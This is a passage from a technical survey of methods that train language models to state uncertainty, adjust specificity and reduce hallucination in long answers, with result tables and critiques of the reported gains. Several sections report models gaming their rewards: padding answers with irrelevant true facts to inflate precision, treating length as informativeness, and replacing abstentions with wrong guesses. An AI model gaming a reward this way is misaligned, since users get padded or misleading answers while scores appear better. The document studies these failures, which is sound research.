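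The GRPO results above show that the first problem isn't always serious, at least when the reward is almost entirely about confidence. The second problem is a reason to be careful about adding a larger bonus for truth or detail to LoVeC. The bonus would discourage marked falsehoods and easy padding, but it might weaken the confidences.

### Saying in words what the model doesn't know

A confidence number after every sentence is easy for software to use but awkward to read. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to mention specific gaps in their knowledge instead. If a model gets a woman's date of birth wrong, the training example replaces that claim with "I am not sure when she was born."

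GPT-4o splits the model's original answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia or search results. It rewrites some of the false claims as statements of uncertainty, leaves the true ones alone, and joins everything into a new text. Yang and colleagues limited the uncertain claims to about 20% so that the text would stay readable. They fine-tuned the model on these texts and then applied DPO to three versions of each answer, ranked as follows:

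1. the version that expresses uncertainty about false claims
2. the original answer
3. a version that expresses uncertainty about true claims and states the false ones

The third version teaches the model not to express doubt about things it knows. The examples also need to reflect the model's own knowledge. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on data built from Mistral-7B's answers, its factual precision on biographies was 69.2%, compared with 71.4% when the data came from its own answers.

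The table shows the average number of claims per answer from Mistral-7B.

| Test | Training | True claims | False claims | Statements of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | None | 17.7 | 27.9 | – |
| Biographies | LoGU | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| LongFact (38 topics) | None | 28.4 | 4.6 | – |
| LongFact (38 topics) | LoGU | 21.8 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| WildHallucinations | None | 20.8 | 8.3 | – |
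| WildHallucinations | LoGU | 18.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Factual precision rose from 38.8% to 65.4% on biographies and from 71.3% to 84.3% on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions not used in training. But the trained model makes 31% fewer true claims in biographies and 23% fewer on LongFact, so Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the method preserves the total information is overstated.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the model was wrong to begin with. In biographies, it gives up 5.4 true claims to avoid 21.4 false ones, which is well worth it. On LongFact, it gives up 6.6 true claims to avoid 2.5 false ones. A user who gains 1 point from each true claim and loses 2 from each false one would be slightly worse off on LongFact, unless the statements of uncertainty are useful in themselves.

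Specific statements of uncertainty are more useful than general caution. When Yang and colleagues told models to express uncertainty but didn't train them to do it, the models often wrote that they had no detailed information about someone's early life. The trained models more often named the missing fact, such as a date. People rated answers as most helpful when about 20% of the claims were uncertain, and said it was useful to learn which important facts the model didn't know. When 60% of the claims were uncertain, helpfulness and fluency fell.

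The biographies lost about 27 claims, true and false, and gained only 6 statements of uncertainty, so readers can't tell that most of those claims were left out. Even where an answer mentions a gap, it doesn't include the model's best guess.

The stated uncertainty isn't always accurate either. Yang and colleagues turned each uncertain claim into a direct question and counted the uncertainty as justified if the model answered wrongly. It was justified for 81% of the uncertain claims in Mistral's biographies, but only 55% of those on LongFact. Some of the training texts also contradict themselves, because the rewriting handles each claim separately. One says that Suthida of Thailand received the title of Queen Consort, and later that the author doesn't know her royal title.

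### Using confidence to decide what to include

A model can also assess its confidence in each claim, hidden from the reader, and include only those with high confidence in its answer. Calibration-Aware Generation, introduced in *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), does this with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer to a question from Reddit that calls for a long factual reply.
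2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step. If the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, the step gets the label "reliable", and otherwise "unreliable".
3. GPT-5 revises the answer to rely only on the reliable steps. It omits or softens anything based on unreliable ones and may not add information.
4. The model learns from about 5,000 such examples to write the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer in one go.

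Smaller models are then trained further to imitate a larger model's predictions on text they generated themselves, a technique called *distillation*.

In a check of 1,000 examples, GPT-5's revisions raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. In a second check, 96% of the revised answers contained nothing new.

Luo and colleagues compared the method with training the model to abstain and with GRPO using two different rewards. One reward combined precision, detail and relevance, and the other was given only to answers with no contradicted claims. The table shows Qwen3-8B's averages over five sets of long-answer questions. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected for that kind of question, capped at 100%. The last column combines precision and recall.

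| Training | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 79.4% | 65.6 |
| Abstention | 32.5% | 32.1% | 30.2 |
| Precision, detail and relevance reward | 60.3% | 78.0% | 65.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 62.7% | 76.2% | 65.8 |
| Calibration-Aware Generation | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.1 |
| The same, with distillation | 69.7% | 76.8% | 70.6 |

The abstention model scores poorly on both precision and recall because a refusal contains no supported claims. Calibration-Aware Generation raises precision by more than 10 points but lowers recall by 6 points, or by 3 with distillation. For the larger Qwen3-14B, precision rises from 62.7% to 72.5% and recall falls by one point.

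The recall figures probably understate how much content the trained models leave out. Their answers are 56% to 63% shorter. Some of the missing text is surely false claims and filler, but recall is capped once an answer has the expected number of supported claims. That number is the median across models, so an answer with twice as many could lose half of them and still score 100%. Recall also counts any supported claim, whether or not the reader needed it.

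The labels control what the model includes. When Luo and colleagues changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable" in the reasoning, the answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. A mistaken label can therefore remove a true and important fact, and the reader has no way of noticing.

A developer can adjust the confidence threshold, which should depend on how serious errors would be, as it does for short answers. Luo and colleagues got the best results with thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5.

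A threshold of 0.4 is lenient. It suits someone for whom a false claim does only two thirds as much harm as a true one does good, and a step can count as reliable even if most of its claims lack support. A doctor would want a much higher threshold, but the model has only two labels, so changing the threshold requires retraining it.

For biographies, giving the model retrieved documents helped far more than Calibration-Aware Generation. Documents raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's combined score from 39.9 to 84.4, while Calibration-Aware Generation without documents raised it to 49.7. With both, the score was 86.5.

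Liu and Wang train a model to list its claims with a probability for each. They remove claims whose probability falls below a threshold, and the final text shows the probabilities of the rest. The threshold can vary by user without retraining. A joint reward produced uniformly high confidence, so they train the probabilities first, using DPO on pairs with the same claims but different confidences. They then use GRPO to make the claims more accurate, excluding the words and numbers that express confidence from the update.

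On LongFact, their method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's claims from 74.5% to 90.2% and the AUROC of its confidences from 0.59 to 0.67. On biographies, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the confidences were less reliable than the original model's, with ECE worsening from 0.12 to 0.19 and AUROC falling from 0.69 to 0.68.

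## Choosing how specific a claim should be

A reward for correctness and confidence doesn't distinguish a precise answer from a vague one if the grader accepts both. Under the combined reward for short answers, "He was born in the twentieth century", stated with 100% confidence, earns the maximum of 1 almost every time. A year with an 80% chance of being right earns only 0.64 on average.

A developer can close this gap with a grader that accepts only the exact year. But then a model that can identify the decade but not the year has to guess a year or decline to answer, and the reader isn't told the decade. The developer can instead score specificity or control it separately.

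### Paying for each bit of information

As an illustration, suppose the reader knows only that Murakami was born in the twentieth century and considers all 100 years equally likely. One *bit* of information halves the number of possibilities. Naming the year cuts 100 possibilities to one, which gives the reader $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits. Naming the decade cuts them to ten, which gives 3.32 bits, and repeating the century gives none.

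Suppose the reward for a correct answer is its information in bits, and the reward for a wrong answer is 0. If the model has a 0.40 chance of getting the year right and a 0.85 chance of getting the decade right, the expected reward is $0.40 \times 6.64 = 2.66$ for the year and $0.85 \times 3.32 = 2.82$ for the decade, so the model should give the decade. A correct year is worth twice as much as a correct decade, so the year has the higher expected reward once its chance of being right exceeds half of 0.85, or about 0.425. Between 0.425 and 0.5, this reward therefore trains the model to give the year even though it is more likely to be wrong than right.

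Finer detail makes this worse. An exact day within the century is worth 15.2 bits, so a 19% chance of getting the day right would be enough for an answer that gives the day to score higher than one that gives only the decade.

A penalty for errors moves the break-even point. If an error subtracts $\lambda$ bits from the score, a claim worth $b$ bits with probability $p$ of being true adds $pb - (1-p)\lambda$ bits on average.

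| Penalty for an error (bits) | Year at 40% earns | Decade at 85% earns | Year wins if its chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.66 | 2.82 | 42.5% |
| 3.32 | 0.66 | 2.33 | 57% |
| 6.64 | −1.33 | 1.83 | 64% |
| 15 | −6.34 | 0.57 | 72% |

If the penalty is above 18.8 bits, naming the decade also has a negative expected score, so the model should not answer unless it is more confident about the year.

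*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes *Reinforced Hesitation*, which uses the same kind of penalty as Kalai and colleagues for answers graded only as right or wrong. The paper suggests a penalty of 1 for wrong answers in homework help and 100 in medical diagnosis, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 50% and 99%. When a correct answer earns $b$ bits and a wrong one loses $\lambda$, the threshold becomes $\lambda/(b+\lambda)$, so a model needs less confidence to make a more informative claim.

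### Grading at several levels of detail

Most question sets list only the most precise answer, so a grader marks a correct decade wrong when the listed answer is an exact date. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed grading against a list of answers ranging from specific to general. If the question is who wrote *The Adding Machine*, the list is "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright". The researchers built such lists for 12,452 questions using a language model and short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

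An answer counts as accurate if it matches any item on the list. If it matches item $i$, its informativeness score is $e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$, where $\lambda$ here sets how fast the score falls as the items get coarser. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so as a training reward this score would always favour guessing over abstaining.

When a model's precise answer is wrong, a less specific one would often have been right. Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT several times when the economist Mark Bils was born, and it answered 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958, with only the year correct. Their method, *Decoding with Response Aggregation*, samples several answers and has a language model write what they have in common, in this case "1958". If the answers have nothing meaningful in common, the model outputs "I don't know".

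Aggregation reduced wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37% on PaLM 2-M, a Google model from 2023. Prompting the model to abstain when unsure reduced errors about as much, but the model then abstained on 20% of questions, compared with 7% with aggregation. Aggregation produced correct but coarser answers to 20% of questions, compared with 5% for prompting.

Some of those coarse answers may be lucky guesses. Yona and colleagues note that a model could guess "Russia" as someone's birthplace from a Russian-sounding name. A correct coarse answer is therefore weak evidence that the model knows anything about the person.

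### Widening the claim until errors are rare enough

Aggregation gives no control over how often the final answer is wrong. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) add that control in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*. They treat a claim as a set of possibilities the speaker leaves open. "I don't know" leaves every possibility open, so abstention is the vaguest possible answer. They argue that making a claim less specific is a better response to doubt than adding a hedge such as "likely", because readers disagree about what the hedge means and software has trouble using it. A vaguer claim is still a plain statement that is either true or false.

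For each question, the method works as follows:

1. Llama 3 8B answers the question 100 times.
2. A stronger model, GPT-4o, lists the distinct answers, and the procedure counts how many samples gave each one.
3. The most common answer forms the first set. GPT-4o then adds the answers closest in meaning, which produces a series of nested sets. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, the set grows to include 2019 before 2016, even if more samples said 2016.
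4. GPT-4o writes a claim for each set that fits every answer inside it and, as far as possible, none outside.
5. The final answer is the claim for the smallest set that contains at least $\tau$ of the 100 samples.

In step 4, the prompt presents the answers as the beliefs of a person who may be mistaken. Without this framing, GPT-4o often ignored answers it recognised as false, so its claims no longer described the smaller model's beliefs.

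The threshold $\tau$ is the same for every question, but the answer is more specific when the samples agree more. At $\tau = 60$, if 70 samples name the same year, the answer gives that year. If the samples are scattered, the claim widens until it covers 60 of them.

A statistical test called Learn-Then-Test chooses the threshold. It needs a set of questions with known answers. For each $\tau$, the test assumes that the true error rate $R(\tau)$ is above a chosen limit $\varepsilon$ and asks how surprising the observed errors would then be. For example, if the true rate were above 30%, there would be only about a 0.2% chance of seeing 120 or fewer errors in 500 questions. The test would reject that assumption and accept the threshold, after allowing for the number of thresholds tried. The result is a guarantee that

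$$\Pr\bigl(R(\tau) \le \varepsilon\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk that the calibration questions were misleading. Simpler methods assume that errors always become rarer as the set grows. Jiang and colleagues avoid that assumption because GPT-4o's claim for a larger set isn't always a weaker version of its claim for a smaller one.

On both SimpleQA and Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches, the method's error rate on new questions stayed within the guaranteed limit and close to it, so the method wasn't meeting the limit by making every answer far vaguer than necessary. A baseline for comparison abstained whenever the most common answer had too few votes. On SimpleQA, where the model is rarely sure of its answers, the vaguer claims were accurate much more often than the answers the baseline gave. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose steadily as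 the claims became vaguer, while abstaining more often didn't reliably improve it.

But this comparison counts a vague answer as equal to a precise one. The grader is instructed to accept any answer that doesn't contradict the correct one, including "Something" when the answer is "Lion" and "Somebody wrote it" when the question asks who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. Jiang and colleagues also describe their small model as more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. GPT-4o's published score of 38.2% comes from a stricter grader that requires the specific answer, so the two scores aren't comparable.

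They did measure how much information the answers lose as accuracy rises. They used a model to estimate how surprising each claim is given the question, with low scores for claims that anyone could have made. The score fell steadily as the threshold rose, but it dropped quickly to a low level when they simply asked Llama to make its answer vaguer, so the nested sets give finer control. However, they didn't combine accuracy and information into one score, which would show whether users are better off with the vaguer answers than with occasional precise ones.

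### What the error guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the average error rate on questions like those used for calibration. With a 20% limit, a system could be wrong on 10% of questions about famous people and 30% of questions about obscure ones. The guarantee also doesn't require answers to be specific, so answering "Something" would satisfy it.

Widening also can't correct an error that the model makes consistently. If all 100 samples give the same wrong answer, the set contains only that answer at every threshold. If many questions are like this, the test may find no threshold that meets a strict limit.

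The full procedure takes too much computation for everyday use, so Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 3,770 examples to directly rewrite a claim to be vague enough for a given level of certainty, such as "would guess" or "are confident". They then applied it to single claims from biographies. The trained rewriters raised the share of claims that Wikipedia supported, and raised it more when the requested level of certainty was higher. Llama without this training didn't reliably follow the same instruction. The guarantee doesn't extend to these rewrites, because the researchers set the levels on SimpleQA and Natural Questions, not on biographies.

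Some rewrites keep useful information. For example, "Kadegaon is located in the Kolhapur district" becomes a statement that the village is in a district of Maharashtra, India. Others keep almost none, as when the claim that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played 10 one-day internationals becomes a claim that the number is "a positive integer". Another replaces a precise date of birth for Tim Whitnall with a statement that no information about it is available, which is a new claim that could easily be false.

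*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) also works claim by claim, and replaces doubtful claims in long answers with less specific ones. A model rates how likely each possible replacement is to be true, using its confidence in the original claim as evidence. This lets the procedure compare several replacements before choosing one, but the ratings are only as reliable as the model's confidence.

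### Preferring the more informative correct answer

A model may know the hospital where Barack Obama was born and still answer "the United States" when asked where he was born. To address this, *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) trains models to give the most informative correct answer they can.

Their data consists of 3,000 questions, each with a ranked list of correct answers. A thousand come from Yona and colleagues' set, where a higher level means a more precise answer. The other two thousand ask for things that have several correct answers, such as the awards someone received. For these, the lowest level is a single answer, the next is a pair, and the top is the complete list. Most of the training data therefore rewards coverage more than specificity.

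Training has two stages. In the first, the model answers each question, and its response determines the training target:

- If the answer is correct but not at the top level, the target is a random answer from the next level up.
- If the answer is already at the top level, the example is skipped.
- If the answer is wrong, the target is "I don't know".

The second stage uses the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 1/\sqrt{j} & \text{for a correct answer at level } j, \\ 0 & \text{for abstaining,} \\ -1 & \text{for a wrong answer,} \end{cases}$$

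where level 1 is the most informative. Cohen and colleagues mostly use this reward to rank answers and then minimise the DPO loss, with the higher-ranked answer as the chosen one. PPO gave similar results on their smallest model.

The reward encourages more caution than its purpose suggests. A level-1 answer needs a chance above 50% of being right to beat abstaining, and a level-2 answer needs 59%, because it earns less when it is right. If the year is level 1 and the decade is level 2, and the decade has an 85% chance of being right, the year has the higher expected reward only when its own chance is above 73%. But the levels depend on which answers are on the list. If the list also includes the day and month, the decade drops to level 4 and its reward falls from 0.71 to 0.5, although it gives the reader just as much information.

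On Yona and colleagues' test, training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 61.1% to 74.8% and its informativeness score from 53.4 to 64.2. Simply fine-tuning on the most informative answers gave 71.5% and 58.0, so the reward contributed to both gains. Leaving out either training stage reduced accuracy to about 65%. On one set of questions with several answers, the model went from listing 8.9% of the correct answers to 17.4%, with no loss of precision.

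Cohen and colleagues also tested the model on five ordinary question sets. They describe the losses in recall, the share of all questions answered correctly, as minor. The table shows results for all the questions in each set, calculated from their precision and recall figures. The original model attempted every question.

| Test | Right before | Right after | Wrong before | Wrong after | Unanswered after |
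|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 53.5% | 47.2% | 46.5% | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| PopQA | 38.5% | 35.9% | 61.5% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 34.9% | 26.2% | 65.1% | 17.9% | 55.9% |
| Natural Questions | 28.9% | 21.5% | 71.1% | 13.3% | 65.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 80.2% | 75.1% | 19.8% | 11.3% | 13.6% |

The fall in errors is large and probably worth the lost answers for most users. But it comes mainly from abstaining, and on Natural Questions and TruthfulQA the model loses about a quarter of its correct answers. Training for informativeness made the model answer some questions more fully and refuse many others.

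The trained model may also have learned to pad its answers. Cohen and colleagues compared 200 of its errors with the original model's answers. In 84% of cases, the original was wrong too. In 13%, the trained model's answer was much longer, and they suspect it had learned to treat length as a sign of informativeness.

### Matching detail to what each model knows

InFact chooses its more detailed targets from the answer key, so it may teach a model to state details it hasn't learned. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, build their targets from the model's own answers instead. Their main questions ask for the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 well-known people. For each question, they sample 20 answers and find the most precise value that at least 16 share, such as a full date, a year or only a century. They fine-tune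 the model to give that value, or "I don't know" if there isn't one.

The scoring resembles the date example. A correct answer scores from 0 for a whole millennium to 1 for the exact day, on a logarithmic scale of how much information it gives. An abstention scores 0, and an error scores −1. A correct year scores 0.54 and a correct decade 0.36, so if the decade is 85% likely to be right, the year must be at least 75% likely to be right to have a higher expected score.

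The table gives the average score on dates, multiplied by 100. The middle column gives the original model's score when all its dates are shortened to the same level of detail, such as the year, using whichever level scores best on the test.

| Model | Original | Best fixed level | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
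| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

Ministral and Qwen beat the best fixed level of precision, which is good evidence that they learned to adjust their precision to each question. LFM scored barely higher than it would have by always naming the century, and Gemma, the largest model, would have scored much higher by never giving a date more specific than the year. On questions about places, fine-tuning raised the three smaller models' scores and slightly lowered Gemma's.

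Gemma's results on other kinds of question show how this training can encourage guessing. Its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 36.2%, but the original model's answers won far more often in an automatic comparison that ranked abstentions above errors. In 916 of the original model's 1,103 wins, the fine-tuned model had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer. Ellinger and Groh suggest that the 16-out-of-20 rule may have encouraged the model to answer even when its samples disagreed, though they didn't try other thresholds.

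A model's answers can also agree with each other and still be wrong. As with Jiang and colleagues' method, a model that gives the same false date 20 times will learn to state it.

### Letting the user choose the required reliability

The trained rewriter accepts a level of certainty, but the other methods all fix the balance between detail and reliability before the user asks anything. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user request a minimum share of correct claims, such as 80%. They call this task *Factuality-Controlled Generation*. The requested share affects which facts a long answer includes, but not how precisely the answer states them.

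The training data started with biographies that Mistral-7B wrote and GPT-4 split into individual claims. Mistral then judged whether each claim was true, and the probability it gave to "True" was used as its confidence in that claim. The claims with the lowest confidence were deleted until the share supported by Wikipedia reached a target percentage, and GPT-4 joined the remaining claims into a new text. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% gave 3,302 training examples about 450 people.

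The table shows how many answers about new people met the requested target.

| Method | 80% target | 90% target | 100% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Instruction only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Instruction and training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Training helped, but setting an accuracy target is still far from reliable. More than four in five answers missed a target of 80% correct facts. An answer with only correct facts also meets every lower target, so a user who wanted 80% would have done better to ask for 100%.

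Part of the shortfall comes from scoring each answer as a pass or a fail. An answer with 20 independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, would reach the 90% target only about two thirds of the time. But that is still far above 12.6%. Mistral's confidence in its own facts probably isn't a reliable enough guide for choosing which ones to include.

Gong and colleagues found that, for a given share of correct facts, the trained model's answers usually contained somewhat more facts. Their measure of informativeness counts true and false facts equally.

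### Vaguer claims or stated probabilities

A vaguer claim is enough for a decision when every possibility it leaves open leads to the same choice. Someone checking whether Murakami was an adult in 1970 needs to know only that he was born in the 1940s. "1949, with 40% confidence" is less useful to them because the other 60% could lie in nearby years or anywhere in the century. Ellinger and Groh make a similar point about "probably March 10, 1879", which leaves the reader unsure whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt.

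Vaguer claims are also less likely to mislead when their stated confidence is lost. If an application removes the confidence or a reader forgets it, the year in this example becomes a plain statement that is wrong 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the decade.

When a reader's decision depends on the details, a vaguer claim leaves out what they need. In Band and colleagues' example of a clinical note, the patient has a 60% chance of having Condition A. Replacing the condition with "a respiratory illness" might make the note right 95% of the time, but the doctor couldn't choose a treatment from it. Readers can work out the decade if the model gives the year as 1949, but they can't recover its best guess at the year from "the 1940s". They also can't tell whether the model left out the year because it had low confidence in it or because it treated the decade as specific enough.

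In the date example, giving both the year and the decade is more informative than giving either alone. Suppose 1949 has a 40% chance, the rest of the 1940s has 45%, and the other decades share the remaining 15%. Suppose also that the reader starts with 100 equally likely years and, after hearing the answer, spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other years. By the log score that Band and colleagues use, the reader gains an average of 1.70 bits from hearing only the year and its probability, 2.24 bits from only the decade and its probability, and 2.79 bits from both. Giving both takes only a few more words: "in the 1940s (85%), most likely 1949 (40%)".

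## Rewards for truth, detail and coverage in long answers

In a long answer, a model chooses which facts to include as well as how precisely to state them. Someone who asks who a person is wants the main facts of that person's life, but an accurate answer can leave most of them out or drift to another subject. Several groups have therefore added reward terms for detail, relevance or required content.

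### Adding detail and relevance to precision

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues proposed a reward that adds up three terms. VeriScore counts the checkable claims in an answer, $T$, and the claims that web search supports, $F$. The reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W,$$

where $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't.

The fraction is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer with no claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The added 1 also slightly favours longer answers. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 0.5, one with ten scores 0.91 and one with fifty scores 0.98. The logarithm rewards the *detail level*, the number of supported claims, but each extra claim adds less than the one before. To set $W$, the original model writes its own answer to the question and then judges which of the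 two answers is better.

An early experiment showed why the reward needs $W$. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available. It then made many true statements about immigration law. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail, but almost none of it was about Wildes.

This kind of padding raises precision as well as detail. If an answer makes 20 claims about Wildes and 14 are true, the first term is 14/21, or 0.67. Adding 20 general claims about the law, 19 of them true, raises it to 33/41, or 0.80. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the detail term adds less than 0.01. If the padding makes the judge prefer the reference answer, the model loses $\mu$, which is 0.1 in the main experiments, and this cancels most of the gain.

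The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions that a larger model wrote to resemble real requests. They first fine-tuned it on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each of about 3,000 questions, then ran GRPO on about 4,000 more questions. The table gives averages over six sets of long-answer questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

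| Terms in the reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
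| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The usual worry about a precision reward is that answers will shrink. This happened in the fine-tuning stage, where choosing the most precise of ten answers cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. GRPO then raised it to 30.0, even though the reward had no term for detail.

The low win rates suggest that some of the added claims were padding. Adding the detail term raised precision further but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues read the answers, they found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. A detail level of 38.3 therefore overstates how much the reader learned.

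The relevance term fixed most of this but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The paper's main model was rewarded only for precision and relevance, with the detail weight $\lambda$ set to 0, so its 23% increase in supported claims over the untrained model doesn't come from a reward for detail. A small detail weight added 13% more supported claims and kept the win rate above 50%. With ten times that weight, the win rate fell below 50% again and unsupported claims rose to 17.0.

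DPO did nearly as well on precision (67.8%) but had a win rate of only 37.8%. The researchers had chosen its training pairs by precision alone. They allowed only pairs of similar length so that the model wouldn't learn to write less, but it could still learn to write about easier things.

In a pair of sample answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model names the wrong founder, makes up a figure for annual emergency visits and lists the philosopher W. V. Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model leaves out these errors and adds the street address, but it gives both the address and the founding year twice. It also says that the hospital has "undergone significant transformations", which is hard to get wrong but tells the reader almost nothing.

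The gains may also be hard to reproduce. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeated the method with a shorter training run of 400 steps. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on a set of general factual requests, roughly a tenth of the published gains, and the level of detail fell. A longer run might have done better, but the method doesn't automatically improve both precision and detail.

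### Full marks only for an answer without errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward with no partial credit. This *Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward* is 1 if a checker finds nothing in the answer that contradicts the retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise.

They argue that a graded score is easier to exploit than an all-or-nothing reward. When they trained a model on the share of supported claims, it learned to add irrelevant true facts and to prefer trivially true general statements, because a graded score gives some credit for each. Under the all-or-nothing reward, an answer with an error gets 0 however many true facts it contains.

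Checking the whole answer at once is also two to four times faster than splitting it into claims. If the search returns only irrelevant pages, every answer to that question scores 1, so GRPO has no training signal from that group. A score based on supported claims would instead penalise true claims for lack of evidence.

To find out which feature mattered, the researchers tried three other rewards. One gave full marks if at least half the claims had support, one used the share of claims that nothing contradicted, and one rated the whole answer from 0 to 10. All three made the model's general answers worse, so a score of 0 or 1 is not enough by itself. Combining a strict score with a check of the whole answer seems to be what worked.

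But this reward does not encourage the model to include information. It is the falsehood-only reward from the Murakami example with 1 added to every score, and under the checker's instructions, omitting information is not an error, so "I don't know" scores as high as a perfect biography. The KL penalty keeps the answers informative by holding the model close to its original behaviour.

The penalty can't fully prevent a shift toward shorter answers. With a weight of 0.001, the best possible policy is practically the original model with every contradicted answer removed. Suppose each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing the check. Removing the failures keeps 59% of answers with five claims but only 4% of answers with thirty. If the original model wrote both lengths equally often, the short answers would become about fourteen times as common as the long ones.

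Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on real chatbot requests that call for facts. In the table, the hallucination rate is the share of false claims, averaged over biographies and WildHallucinations. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use a model judge to compare answers to general requests.

| Reward | Hallucination rate | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| Quality rating from a model judge | 65.4% | 55.0 | 18.0 |
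| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 53.9 | 17.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward cut hallucination by 39.3% in relative terms and hardly changed the scores for general quality. The graded reward reduced hallucination almost as much, so the two differ mainly in quality.

That comparison puts graded rewards at a disadvantage, though, because the graded reward it uses has no relevance term. In the Llama experiments, rewarding precision alone also lowered the win rate, and adding a relevance term restored it.

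On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model made about 16 fewer false claims per biography. On AlpacaEval, the answers became shorter and won about as often as before. This is strong evidence that an all-or-nothing reward can preserve content, at least when most of what the model leaves out is false.

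On short questions, the model learned to abstain. It declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When prompted to answer every question, it was as accurate as before training, so training hadn't erased its knowledge.

These results required carefully chosen settings. In one ablation, a model trained with a KL weight of 0.001 wrote very short answers, which lowered its AlpacaEval score. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. The main 8B run used 0.001 without the problem, so the right value seems to depend on the model. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if any of ten general benchmarks fell by more than 10%, and that rule should get part of the credit for preserving usefulness.

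### Checklists of what an answer should contain

A reward that counts supported claims gives as much credit for a scientist's middle name as for their main discovery. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards coverage, using a separate checklist for each question.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a list of points that a good answer should include, based on a reference document if there is one. GPT-OSS-120B then merges the lists, removes duplicates and keeps at most 25 points. A point is required if either list marks it as required, and optional otherwise.

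Let $r_t$ be the number of required points and $r_c$ the number the answer covers, with $o_t$ and $o_c$ the same for optional points. The coverage score is

$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if a required point is missing,} \\[2mm] 0.8 + 0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if none is missing.} \end{cases}$$

Optional points raise the score only if the answer covers every required point. On a checklist with ten required and five optional points, an answer that covers eight of the required ones scores 0.64, with or without optional points. Covering all ten raises the score to 0.8, and adding two optional points raises it to 0.88. If a checklist has no optional points, full coverage scores 0.8.

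*Grounding* means that a supplied document, or reliable world knowledge if there is no document, supports a claim. Let $G$ be 1 if every factual sentence in the answer has such support, and 0 otherwise. The paper compares five rewards:

- **Truth only:** $G$.
- **Truth, detail and relevance:** $G + 0.1\log(1+F) + 0.1W$, adapted from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Here $F$ counts supported sentences.
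- **Checklist only:** $C$.
- **Truth and checklist:** $0.5G + 0.5C$.
- **Mixed:** $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W$.

The researchers trained each model with GRPO on 4,000 questions, half of which came with a document. They tested the trained models on questions about documents, on LongFact, and on biographies with and without a reference text. The table also includes two kinds of task unlike the training questions. CL-bench tests whether a model can learn from material in its prompt, and the writing column shows the win rate on creative writing. The second model is an 8B version of Llama that was trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

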